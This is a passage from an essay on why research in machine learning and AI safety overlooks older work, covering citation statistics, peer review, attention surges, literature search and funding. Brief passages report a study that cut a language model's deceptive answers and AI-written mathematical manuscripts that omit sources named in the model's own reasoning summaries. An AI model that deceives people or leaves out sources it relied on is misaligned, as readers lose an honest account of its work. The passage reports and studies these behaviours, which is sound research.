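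*How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures, based on 138,049 citations among papers from NeurIPS and the main NLP and vision conferences. Between 2022 and 2024, NeurIPS papers cited NLP papers 0.38 times as often as they would have if citations had been chosen at random from the collection, vision papers 0.65 times as often, and other NeurIPS papers 2.26 times as often. NLP makes up 41% of the collection, vision 30% and NeurIPS 29%, so about 16 of every 100 citations from NeurIPS papers went to NLP, 19 to vision and 65 to NeurIPS.

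Papers on the same subject have good reason to cite each other, so random picking shouldn't be the goal. Saphra's figures count papers, while these count citations, so comparing them doesn't show how much the gap has narrowed. Still, NeurIPS papers in those years cited vision slightly more than NLP, even though language models were taking over AI research and the collection contained more NLP papers.

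In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how separate AI safety is from AI ethics, the field that includes most work on fairness. They analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of co-author ties joined people in the same group. They call the links between the groups fragile because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the authors' labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from a few people having many co-authors and would exist without any divide.

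Their better evidence is that chains of up to five co-author links connected 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% after shuffling, a real but modest gap. By their own keyword test, 51% of authors with at least two papers had worked on both subjects.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report a much starker split in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026). They had a language model rate how much 3,536 safety and ethics papers engaged with the other field, and classed 95.4% as disengaged. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but any paper that never addressed the other field got the lowest rating. A paper on a faster way to train probes, for example, has no particular reason to discuss ethics. They also warn that fields that coexist without learning from each other may rediscover each other's concepts, but they did not measure how often this happens.

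### Forums, chat servers and the case against publishing

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh could collect ethics papers from two conferences. To find safety papers, they also had to search the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, because the field had no peer-reviewed conference devoted solely to it and new results often came out as preprints or blog posts.

*Researching Alignment Research* (2022) counted 2,138 posts on the AI Alignment Forum and 707 arXiv papers on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people want. Theoretical work was mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. The three-to-one ratio probably exaggerates the forum's share, because a post can be much shorter than a paper and the first search of arXiv missed recent papers.

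Forums are fast, and their readers can correct mistakes in public. Within months of the first posts about causal scrubbing, for example, a forum reader noticed that it resembled Geiger's work. But outsiders may never see the discussion. *Researching Alignment Research* concludes that the emphasis on speed had made the field opaque and hard for young researchers to enter. Some discussion of mechanistic interpretability was even less accessible because it took place on the chat services Discord and Slack or at invitation-only workshops.

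Saphra and Wiegreffe report that some people in the alignment community also argued against publishing interpretability research at all, because it might help others build dangerous AI. The worry is reasonable, since anyone who understands why a network works may also see how to improve it. But it is a poor reason to post on a public forum instead of arXiv. People looking for ways to improve their models could read the forum too, so the main effect was to hide the results from academics who didn't know the forum existed. Private channels protect results better, but they also make it more likely that someone else will repeat the work.

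### Advice to read less

Casper, who accused the safety community of renaming old problems, also wrote in 2023 of often hearing its members advise juniors to start projects instead of spending much time on the literature. Nobody has measured how common this advice was. Casper agreed that nothing can replace project experience, but thought the advice would make those who followed it insular.

One argument for reading older work selectively is that most of it won't help. In an online debate about how much academic research contributes to safety, one safety researcher argued that the core problems need focused attention and that people working on something else will probably not produce much that is useful for solving them. This may be true on average, but spam researchers and educational testers still produced results that safety researchers later needed. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), an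 interpretability survey that Casper co-wrote, has 21 subsections, only four of which consist in significant part of work from the safety community.

Reading lists whose earliest papers dated from 2021 or 2022 had a similar effect. They made sense for newcomers who wanted to start experimenting quickly on current language models, because much of the earlier NLP research used network designs that were no longer in use. But the lessons of that research about baselines still applied, and newcomers would not have known to look for them.

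One of the older community's own rules discouraged mechanistic interpretability researchers from submitting to its conferences, as Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge. Until early 2024, ACL did not let authors post a preprint under their own names from a month before a conference's submission deadline until the decision. The rule was meant to stop reviewers from favouring famous authors, but it gave people used to sharing results immediately a reason to publish elsewhere.

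The policy made NLP specialists less likely to review those researchers' work, but it can't explain why the researchers overlooked NLP papers that had been online for years. ACL had set up a conference track for interpretability in 2020, and the BlackboxNLP workshop, which began in 2018, was one of the most popular at any ACL conference. Both had trouble attracting the newer community, even after Yonatan Belinkov, one of the workshop's founders, publicly invited that community to submit.

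### What reviewers can catch

Peer reviewers are supposed to notice missing references, but two experiments at NeurIPS show how much the outcome of review depends on who the reviewers are. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two separate committees judge the same 166 submissions. The committees disagreed on 43 (26%). Each accepted about a quarter of the papers, so if they had chosen at random they would have disagreed on about 39%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23%, and again each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

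Neither experiment recorded whether anyone noticed a missing reference, so we can only infer its relevance to neglected work. Reviewers can point out an older paper only if they know it or look for it. If one potential reviewer in ten knows the paper and each submission gets four reviewers at random, the chance that at least one of them knows it is 1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or 34%. If one in a hundred knows it, the chance is 4%. Reviewers usually come from the same community as the authors, so they tend to have the same gaps in their reading. Peer review is hardly relevant to two of the cases, because *Toy Models* came out on a company website and *Concrete Problems* as a preprint.

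Reviewers also have far more to read than they used to. NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions in 2014, 9,122 in 2021 and 21,575 in 2025, and ICLR received more than 19,000 for its 2026 conference. Khanbayov and Kurban found that the number of papers accepted by five leading conferences rose from 2,445 in 2017 to 19,800 in 2025. The committees disagreed no more often in 2021 than in 2014, although NeurIPS submissions had grown more than fivefold. This is some evidence that growth up to 2021 didn't make reviewers miss more, but submissions have more than doubled since then, and the comparison doesn't cover those years.

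A later survey can correct an omission that reviewers missed. In October 2025 arXiv announced that its computer science section would accept surveys and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Generative AI had made surveys easy to produce, and arXiv had been receiving hundreds a month, many of them little more than annotated bibliographies.

arXiv's rule should make careful surveys easier to find, but it could also delay or exclude papers that draw attention back to neglected work. *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's history of adversarial machine learning, appeared as a preprint in December 2017, months before its journal publication. *Mechanistic?* appeared at the BlackboxNLP workshop, and arXiv says that workshop review is generally not enough. If arXiv's moderators had classed *Mechanistic?* as a position paper, the rule would probably have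 kept it off the site that most machine learning researchers use.

### Two surges of attention

Research on adversarial examples grew sharply after 2014. Nicholas Carlini, who helped to break many of the defences, kept a public list of papers. It had more than 1,000 entries by November 2019, when Carlini last updated a guide for newcomers that links to it, and 13,697 when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Researchers at Waseda have continued the list with a classifier trained on the original entries, and found another 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026. The list grew by roughly 2,200 papers a year between late 2019 and 2025, so interest does not appear to be declining, although the change of method makes the latest figure less certain.

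The surge in mechanistic interpretability is newer and much smaller. At the five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied, the number of papers with that keyword rose from 13 in 2023 to 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. Their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.1% to 0.5%. The counts greatly understate the amount of work because they leave out forum posts, company websites and papers that used other names.

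Grants from charities and training programmes such as MATS had brought people into the field before these papers appeared. Student societies at elite universities held meals where members discussed interpretability and the risk of human extinction. In 2024 the computer scientist Sasha Rush said that people who had not yet started a doctorate were the most excited about mechanistic interpretability. This fits the idea that money and recruitment contributed to the surge, but the excitement also attracted money, and the available figures can't separate the two effects.

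Sparse autoencoders were at the centre of the surge. Saphra and Wiegreffe list eleven follow-ups to *Towards Monosemanticity* from 2024 alone. In the essay *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a researcher in the field recalls great excitement in 2023 and especially 2024, followed by colleagues saying that the method doesn't work. The researcher calls this an overcorrection. This account of the change in mood is one person's impression, though it fits the disappointing comparisons with simpler tools in 2025. The number of conference papers on mechanistic interpretability was still rising that year, perhaps because papers usually take months to go from idea to conference.

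Khanbayov and Kurban also tried to predict which topics would surge. Their rule looks for keywords that have become common only in the past three years and are spreading quickly across conferences. It missed "interpretability", which grew 4.4-fold after 2022, because the word had been in use since before 2020. In the 2025 data, it did flag "mechanistic interpretability", a newer term. The rule can therefore treat an old subject as new when it gets a new name. Khanbayov and Kurban expect 300 to 500 papers a year on mechanistic interpretability by 2027, but this forecast deserves caution because only 27% of the topics that the rule flagged in an earlier test went on to surge.

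### Do surges bury older work?

A surge could bury older work by filling reading lists and surveys with new papers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review from July 2026, covers work from 2018 onwards, with an emphasis on 2025 and 2026. It excludes "outdated works" unless they are relevant to the field's foundations or to recent methods. A strict cut-off at 2018 would leave out the first probes and Arora's paper on word senses, both from 2016. They could still be included as foundations, but only if the reviewers already knew that they were foundational.

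Surges of attention can also revive older work. Carlini's guide for newcomers recommends reading the 2013 paper by Biggio's group first, before anything by the deep-learning researchers who usually get the credit. Many of the thousands of people then entering the field may have first learned of the older paper there. In November 2026, when interest in mechanistic interpretability was far greater than it had been in 2020, Barez and colleagues traced its methods back to research from before 2020.

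In several cases, researchers overlooked the older work at first, but someone drew attention to it again within a few years. *Wild Patterns* appeared four years after Szegedy's paper on adversarial examples. Hutchinson and Mitchell published their history of test fairness two years after the new fairness criteria, and *Mechanistic?* came three years after the newer interpretability community turned to language models. For sparse coding, the gap was only a year, between *Toy Models* and *Towards Monosemanticity*.

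This pattern probably makes surges look better than they are, because it would omit cases in which nobody wrote the history. In two of the four cases, the people who restored the credit belonged to the overlooked group. Biggio had co-written the 2013 attack, and Saphra and Wiegreffe came from NLP. If the earlier researchers have retired or moved on, there may be nobody left with both the knowledge and the motive to object.

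It is also unclear whether the surges caused the revivals. The explanation is plausible because a larger field has more people who might come across an old paper and more readers for anyone who writes about it. A better test would compare the yearly citations of papers such as Dalvi's through the surge with those of similar papers on subjects that had no surge.

Even when a surge of attention restores credit to older papers, researchers may not apply the lessons in them. By 2019, newcomers to research on adversarial examples had Carlini's reading list, a published history and detailed guidelines for testing defences. Six years later, most of the language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues examined had still been tested only against weak attacks.

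## Ways to find neglected work earlier

Most histories that restored credit to older work appeared after later researchers had done without it. To find such work in time, a researcher has to guess which other fields have faced the same problem and what researchers there called it. AI tools can now do much of the searching, but they also lose sources in new ways.

### Searching by hand

Suppose a researcher in 2019 plans to compare neural networks with centered kernel alignment (CKA), the similarity score that Kornblith and colleagues have just proposed, and wants to know its faults first. If she searches for "neural network similarity", she will mostly find papers from her own field, but the people who knew about the score's main fault worked in other fields.

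A researcher can start by describing her problem without machine learning terms. For example, she may have two tables of numbers with the same rows, often with more columns than rows, and want a single number for how well they agree. A statistician would call this a matrix correlation for high-dimensional data, which is almost exactly the title of the paper she needs, published by Smilde and colleagues in 2009. If she doesn't know the statistical terms, she can look in a textbook or ask a language model.

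Next, the researcher can search for older names for the same idea. If she is working with linear CKA, she can also search for the RV coefficient, which Kornblith and colleagues state is equivalent. Someone studying reward hacking could try "misspecified fitness function", "Goodhart's law" and economists' work on paying for several tasks at once.

She should then follow citations in both directions. Kornblith's reference list leads back to the 1976 paper on the RV coefficient. Google Scholar lists the papers that cite the 1976 one, and she can search within them for words such as "bias" or "high-dimensional". This should bring her to Smilde's paper and to Josse and Holmes's 2013 review, which gives the score to expect by chance. Searching for later citations matters most when a method's critics wrote long after its inventors, because reference lists only lead to older work.

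She could also ask someone whose job involves comparing tables of gene measurements. One email might replace the rest of the search if it goes to the right field. Persi Diaconis asked everyone he could think of in America about his problem, but the people who could have helped were in the Soviet Union.

All this is easier to describe in hindsight, and a real search would have many more dead ends. But some searches would have been simple even without hindsight. The 2021 paper that used sparse coding on BERT has "transformer", "dictionary learning" and "superposition" in its title, so anyone who searched for those words in 2022 would probably have found it.

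A researcher who finds a useful field still has to work out which of its methods apply. *A Path Already Walked* attempts this for network neuroscience, which studies the brain as a graph of connected regions. It argues that mechanistic interpretability should borrow that field's null models (random networks used for comparison) and its list of known mistakes. It proposes eight ideas to test on language models and describes what result would count against each. It reports no experiments, so whether borrowing from network neuroscience helps is still unknown.

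### Joining two literatures

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed that two sets of papers can together imply something that neither contains. One set was about Raynaud's syndrome, in which the blood vessels of the fingers close up in the cold. According to those papers, patients tended to have thick blood, sticky platelets and vessels that tightened too readily. The other set reported that fish oil made blood thinner, platelets less sticky and vessels less prone to tighten. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other. Swanson put the findings together and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

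In general, the method starts from a problem C and collects the conditions B that researchers have linked to it. It then looks for treatments or ideas A that other researchers have linked to B, and keeps only those that nobody has yet connected with C.

*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a double-blind trial in which 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil. Fish oil delayed attacks in patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease, but not in the others. The trial was small, and it is unclear whether Swanson's paper prompted it, but the result supports his guess that fish oil could help people with Raynaud's.

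The method produces too many candidates. If papers on a problem mention 100 conditions, and other papers link each condition to 100 substances, there can be 10,000 pairs to check, most of them worthless. Swanson chose among candidates by reading, while later researchers used software to rank them. In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues trained word vectors on millions of materials science abstracts and ranked compounds by how close their vectors were to the vector for "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. To test the ranking, they used only abstracts from before a given year and checked which compounds researchers later studied. The top 50 compounds were about eight times as likely as random ones to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years.

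A similar proposal for AI safety is to search ordinary technical papers systematically for results that bear on safety although the researchers had other aims, as with the bicycle that rode in circles. Experts could read the papers, but there are too few experts. The public could send in suggestions, but many would probably be bad. The most promising option is to have a language model flag papers and explain their relevance, while safety researchers correct its choices.

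The proposal raises the question of how to tell whether such a search works. Researchers could adapt Tshitoyan's test by giving a tool only papers published before 2013 and seeing whether it picks out the work on evading spam filters. The tool's model would also have to be trained only on text from before 2013, because a current model's training data already shows which papers turned out to matter.

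### The lost solutions to Erdős's problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems scattered through his papers. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them in early 2023, partly because it was hard to keep track of which ones people had solved and which they had forgotten (Quanta Magazine). His website listed a problem as open if he knew of no solution.

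In October 2025 several mathematicians found that ChatGPT could correct the list. On 12 October Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 Pro had found a 20-year-old solution to problem 339. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney had been using ChatGPT to check the literature when it found a reference for one problem. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then used it to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven.

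Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that Weil deleted the post after other researchers pointed out that the solutions had already been published. The mockery that followed obscured how useful the search had been. Bloom called it "surprising and useful" in The New York Times' *AI technology has solved something not even the smartest humans can*, and mentioned that one of the papers was in German. Scientific American later reported that AI tools had helped to get about 100 problems marked as solved since that October, mostly through literature search. Such searches remain just as valuable now that AI has solved many famous problems outright.

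*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) attributes such finds to the model's ability to search for a concept instead of a particular field's words for it. If so, the model should help when an idea has been renamed and keyword search fails. The paper, to which Bubeck contributed, collects successes, so it can't show how often such searches find nothing.

Mathematics also suits this kind of search unusually well. An Erdős problem is a precise statement, Bloom had already listed it, and a mathematician can tell whether an old proof settles it. The researcher with the similarity score has no such list, so she would have to think to ask whether the score is biased, and then judge whether a paper about gene measurements answers her question.

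Most controlled tests of literature search use easier tasks than finding neglected work. *LitSearch* (Ajith et al., 2024) contains 597 questions about recent papers in machine learning and NLP. The best tool tested put the right paper among its first five results about three-quarters of the time. A tool could do well on this test without ever finding a paper from another field or an earlier decade.

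### Old ideas in new words

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 NLP experts to look for uncredited borrowing in 50 research proposals and papers written by language models. In an earlier study, experts had rated such proposals as more novel than human ones. Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to assume that the ideas had a source and to find it. For 12 of the 50 documents (24%), the experts found earlier work that matched all or a large part of the method, and the people who wrote that work agreed. The figure was 36% including cases in which Gupta and Pruthi could not reach those people.

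The earlier study had showcased one of the matching proposals, which was about measuring how uncertain a language model is. Its method corresponded step by step to that of a 2023 paper, but it used the term "resonance graph" where the paper used "weighted adjacency matrix". A human reader who searched for the new term would not have found the old paper.

Gupta and Pruthi call this plagiarism, but "renaming" is a safer term because a model may reproduce an idea without any record of where it came from. They acknowledge that telling experts to expect copying may have led them to overestimate it. In four cases, the researchers who did the earlier work lowered the experts' similarity score by at least two points on a five-point scale, and the final figures include these corrections. The study also had no human comparison. Experts who searched 50 human proposals just as suspiciously would find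 some borrowing, and without knowing how much, it is hard to say how much worse the models were.

A second experiment compared how well language models recognise a copied source with how well they find one. GPT-4o rewrote 480 papers as disguised proposals, and the models then had to identify the copying. GPT-4o recognised the match 89% of the time when it had a proposal and its source side by side, but succeeded 68.5% of the time when it first had to find the source through an academic search engine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate fell from 88.8% to 51.3%. Two specialised services, OpenScholar and Turnitin, caught none of the 36 proposals that Gupta and Pruthi gave them. All these systems date from 2024 or early 2025, and the Erdős finds suggest that later models search much better.

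### Which papers models choose

A language model may find a neglected paper and still leave it out of its answer, because models tend to cite papers that are already highly cited. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references from ten language models in four fields. Among the real references, the median paper had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in those fields.

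Studies disagree about whether models also avoid old papers. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes large experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which models preferred recent work. *Citing Less Critically* found the opposite, especially when models cited a paper for contrast. It also found that models draw on papers by people less closely connected to the writer. This could help researchers find neglected work, since their colleagues tend to have read the same things they have.

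The bias has causes other than fame. To hide how famous each paper was, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, kept the titles and abstracts of 120 real papers on one topic but invented new names for the researchers, shuffled the years and removed the citation counts. They then showed eleven models random sets of 30 papers and let them cite at most ten. The twelve papers that a model favored most got between 23% and 30% of its citations, compared with 15.6% if it had chosen at random.

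Each model left between 2 and 20 of the 120 papers uncited, although each paper had appeared about 30 times. If a model picked ten papers out of 30 at random each time, the chance of it passing over a given paper all 30 times would be (2/3)<sup>30</sup>, or about one in 190,000. The models also tended to leave out the same papers, and agreement was nearly as high across three companies as within one, so asking several models is not much of a safeguard. The best mixture of all eleven models still had 55% of the excess concentration.

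Eight human experts did the same task on 53 of the sets and showed no common favourites, but one of them did most of the work, which weakens the comparison. All 120 papers had between 50 and 500 citations, so the experiment does not cover very obscure ones. When Alemohammad and colleagues set no limit on the number of citations, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable favouritism. A researcher looking for neglected work should therefore ask for a long list and shorten it herself.

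### Sources that disappear between search and paper

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by its AI, covering 372 groups of problems. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, examined 38 of the groups to see which ideas were new, and found several constructions close to earlier work that the manuscripts did not cite. In two cases, the missing sources appear in OpenAI's published summaries of the model's reasoning. The summary for a result on electrically charged gases refers six times to work by Cheverry and Ibrahim, but the manuscript never mentions them. The manuscript on disordered magnetic systems omits two earlier pairs of researchers who are named in its summary.

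Only the summaries make clear that these two cases are missing citations, not rediscoveries. The summaries serve the same purpose as the private notebook in Eiseley's argument about Darwin. Where they don't mention the earlier work, it is unclear whether the model drew on it.

Xie's comparisons are provisional because AI systems did the initial reading, some entries had no fresh literature search, and the 38 groups were among the most famous. It should still be easy to reduce how often papers leave out sources that a model found. A program can compare the sources in the model's search record with those in the finished paper and flag each omission for a person to approve.

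### Can models tell what matters?

A search that returns 500 possibly relevant papers helps only if somebody can pick out the important ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models on a related skill, judging proposals for safety research. Experienced safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, and models then tried to pick the one the researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs where the preference was clear. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, picked correctly 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would do so 77% of the time. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, scored near chance.

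With 92 pairs, a model that guesses would typically score within about 5 points of 50%, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The test is also hard for people. The researchers agreed only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals with one another. Baig and colleagues raised agreement to 77% by adding a discussion and keeping only the pairs where the scorers were confident and the scores were far apart. One reader of the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

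Two other tests measure judgement by what the research community does next, which makes them less suitable here. *TastyBench* found that models were poor at predicting how quickly papers would gain citations, but a neglected paper gains citations slowly however good it is. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the papers that people published in 2026. A proposal that revived a neglected idea would probably match none of those papers and so appear to be a failure. However, *IdeaTaste* also had experts review proposals without knowing which came from AI, and the proposals that matched no human paper did worst. This suggests that most of them were weak ideas rather than overlooked opportunities.

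For now, then, it makes sense to let models search widely and have people judge what they find.

### Paying for reviews and re-tests

Institutions can pay for searches that no individual has time to do. Medicine has the most experience with funding such searches. Cochrane, a charity that publishes reviews of medical evidence, has teams update some of its reviews as new studies appear, and calls these "living" reviews. In 2007 Kaveh Shojania and colleagues examined 100 medical reviews and found that new evidence called for an update to 23% of them within two years. For 7%, that evidence had already appeared by the day the review was published. These figures show that reviews go out of date quickly, which is a different problem from overlooking old work.

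The closest equivalent in AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, which about 100 experts wrote with the backing of some 30 governments. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in early 2026. It focuses on current risks and evidence, so it is unlikely to uncover statistics papers from 2009. A funder that wanted a review to find such work would have to ask for it, for instance by requiring a section on what other fields call the same problem. The review would also have to pass peer review before arXiv's computer science section would accept it.

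Replication grants pay researchers to repeat earlier experiments. In 2016 the Dutch research council NWO set aside €3 million over three years to repeat important studies. The best evidence that replication could help machine learning comes from a project on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. In 2019 Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tried to reproduce 18 new neural-network methods from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and simple older methods could often beat six of those. Researchers who add an older method when they repeat an experiment can discover that the field has neglected it, which they would miss if they repeated the experiment exactly as published.

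In 2025 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that machine learning conferences open a track for refutations and critiques, which would give such results somewhere to appear. ECIR, a European conference on search technology, has had a track for reproducibility papers since 2015. A separate track may matter less for papers that expose spectacular failures, because reviewers already reward them. The paper by Athalye and colleagues that broke most of the ICLR 2018 defences won a best paper award at ICML, and Ferrari Dacrema's paper won one at its own conference. A track would do more for papers that report a smaller problem, such as a similarity score that is too high. But publishing refutations is only part of the remedy, since even frequent refutations did not stop researchers from testing language-model defences against weak attacks.

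### Awards and workshops

Test-of-time awards cost a conference little but are badly designed for finding neglected work. ICLR and ICML gave theirs to papers from their own past conferences, so neither award could have gone to the 2013 gradient attack, which had appeared elsewhere. An award could instead go to an old paper from any field that turned out to contain a result people needed. Comparing the winner's later citations with those of similar papers would show whether the award made a difference.

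Workshops can bring people from two fields into the same room, and an experiment suggests that meeting in person matters. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned researchers at Harvard Medical School to 90-minute sessions where they shared ideas before applying for grants. Two people who had been in the same session were 75% more likely to apply together than two who had not, although most pairs still didn't. Applying together differs from learning of each other's older results, but it requires some of the same conversation.

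Joint workshops have worked less well in machine learning. Deep-learning researchers overlooked the work on spam filters despite the 2007 NIPS workshop, and BlackboxNLP struggled to attract the newer interpretability community. The people who attend joint workshops probably already read both fields.

NeurIPS held a Retrospectives Workshop in 2019, where researchers reflected on their own earlier papers. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog include the workshop's summary in their survey of the history of machine learning. They want the field to make room for dedicated historical research, partly because tracing where ideas came from leads to fairer credit. Several people have already done such research without pay, including Biggio and Roli, and Hutchinson and Mitchell. Funding it would matter most where nobody from the overlooked group is left to do it.

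### Grants for other fields and neglected approaches

Ordinary grant committees tend to disfavour proposals that cross fields. In 2016 Lindell Bromham and colleagues analysed more than 18,000 applications to an Australian research programme and found that the more interdisciplinary a proposal was, the less likely it was to win funding. The interdisciplinary proposals may have been worse on average, but the finding at least gives funders a reason to set some money aside for such work.

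The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from technology, did this for AI safety in 2015. It gave about $7 million to 37 projects, many of them led by academics who had not worked on safety before. Some of the grantees did work that safety researchers still consider relevant, but the programme had no comparison group, so we don't know what they would have done without the money. A narrower grant might be easier to assess. It could pay for a few days of a statistician's time to review a new similarity score, or a security expert's time to try to break a new defence, before publication.

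Funders also look for approaches that few people are pursuing. Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, has long used neglectedness as one of its criteria for choosing causes. In one of its calls for work on testing AI systems, it expected to make grants of $0.2 million to $5 million, and anyone could apply. An open call reaches people who already know they have something to offer, but not a specialist in educational testing who has never heard that computer scientists are arguing about fairness.

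The software company AE Studio searches more deliberately, and has spent some of its own money on what it calls neglected approaches to alignment. One draws on research into how the brain represents oneself and other people in overlapping ways during empathy. AE Studio's researchers trained a language model to represent itself and others more similarly, and the share of deceptive answers in a simple test fell from 73.6% to 17.2%. The result is promising, though the test was narrow. However, a funder looking for neglected approaches may find one that nobody is working on without finding any forgotten result.

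### When rediscovery is cheaper

Searching takes time that a researcher could spend on experiments. Suppose a search takes *s* hours and has a probability *p* of finding that somebody has already done the project. Doing the project takes *r* hours, reading and understanding the older paper takes *a*, and an independent replication would be worth *v* hours of anyone's time. The search pays for itself if

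*p*(*r* − *a* − *v*) > *s*.

Clancy estimated that someone else gets the result first in roughly 2.5% of projects. For a project of 1,000 hours and an old paper that takes 40 hours to understand, the expected saving from a search is 0.025 × 960, or 24 hours, if the replication is worth nothing. That would justify two or three working days of searching. If the replication is worth 400 hours, the expected saving drops to 0.025 × 560, or 14 hours, and a two-day search is a slight waste. If an AI tool cuts the search to two hours, the search is worth doing in both cases.

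The calculation leaves out partial overlaps, which are probably more common than complete ones. An older paper that covers only part of a project may still supply a control, a proof or a warning. The calculation also relies on a survey, so it misses cases that respondents had not noticed. Both omissions make searching look less useful than it is.

When an experiment is quick, rediscovering a result can take less time than finding it in the literature. Feeding two tables of random numbers into CKA takes a few minutes and shows that the score can be high for unrelated data. Finding Smilde's paper would take longer, and a researcher who had run the test would understand the problem better. Starting with experiments also suits someone new to a field, who may not understand the older papers until she has tried the problem herself. She can search the literature more thoroughly before she publishes,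 when she knows what she has found.

A rediscovery is a more convincing replication if the second team did not know what result to expect. But somebody has to compare the two results afterwards and notice that they match, or neither will make the other more credible.

Relying on rediscovery is hardest to justify when a mistake looks like success. A researcher who tests a defence against a weak attack gets a good score, so she has no reason to look for a stronger attack. Probes that memorised their labels and similarity scores that rose with layer width misled researchers in the same way. More experiments of the same kind would only have made them more confident. If people will also rely on the result, for instance by putting a defence into a product, spending a few days searching the literature is far better than waiting for someone to discover the mistake.
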